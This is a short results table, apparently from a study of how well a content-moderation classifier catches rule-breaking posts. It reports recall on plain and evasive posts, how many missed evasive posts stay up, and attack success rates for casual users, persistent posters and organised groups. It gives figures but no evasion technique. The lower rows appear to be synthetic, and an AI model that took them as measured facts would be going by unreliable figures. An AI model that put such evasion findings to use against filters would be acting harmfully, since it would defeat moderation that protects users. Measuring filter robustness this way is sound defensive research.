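| Evasive share of rule-breaking posts | 1,250 | 20% | 18–22% |
| Recall on plain posts | 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |
| Recall on evasive posts | 250 | 20% | 16–25% |
| Recall on all rule-breaking posts | 1,250 | 76% | 74–78% |
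| Missed evasive posts still up after a week, despite human reviewers and user reports | 200 | 75% | 69–80% |
| Attack success, casual user, one attempt | 500 | 70% | 66–74% |
| Attack success, persistent poster, one attempt | 300 | 71% | 66–76% |
| Attack success, persistent poster, up to seven attempts | 300 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Attack success, organised group | 300 | 90% | 86–93% |
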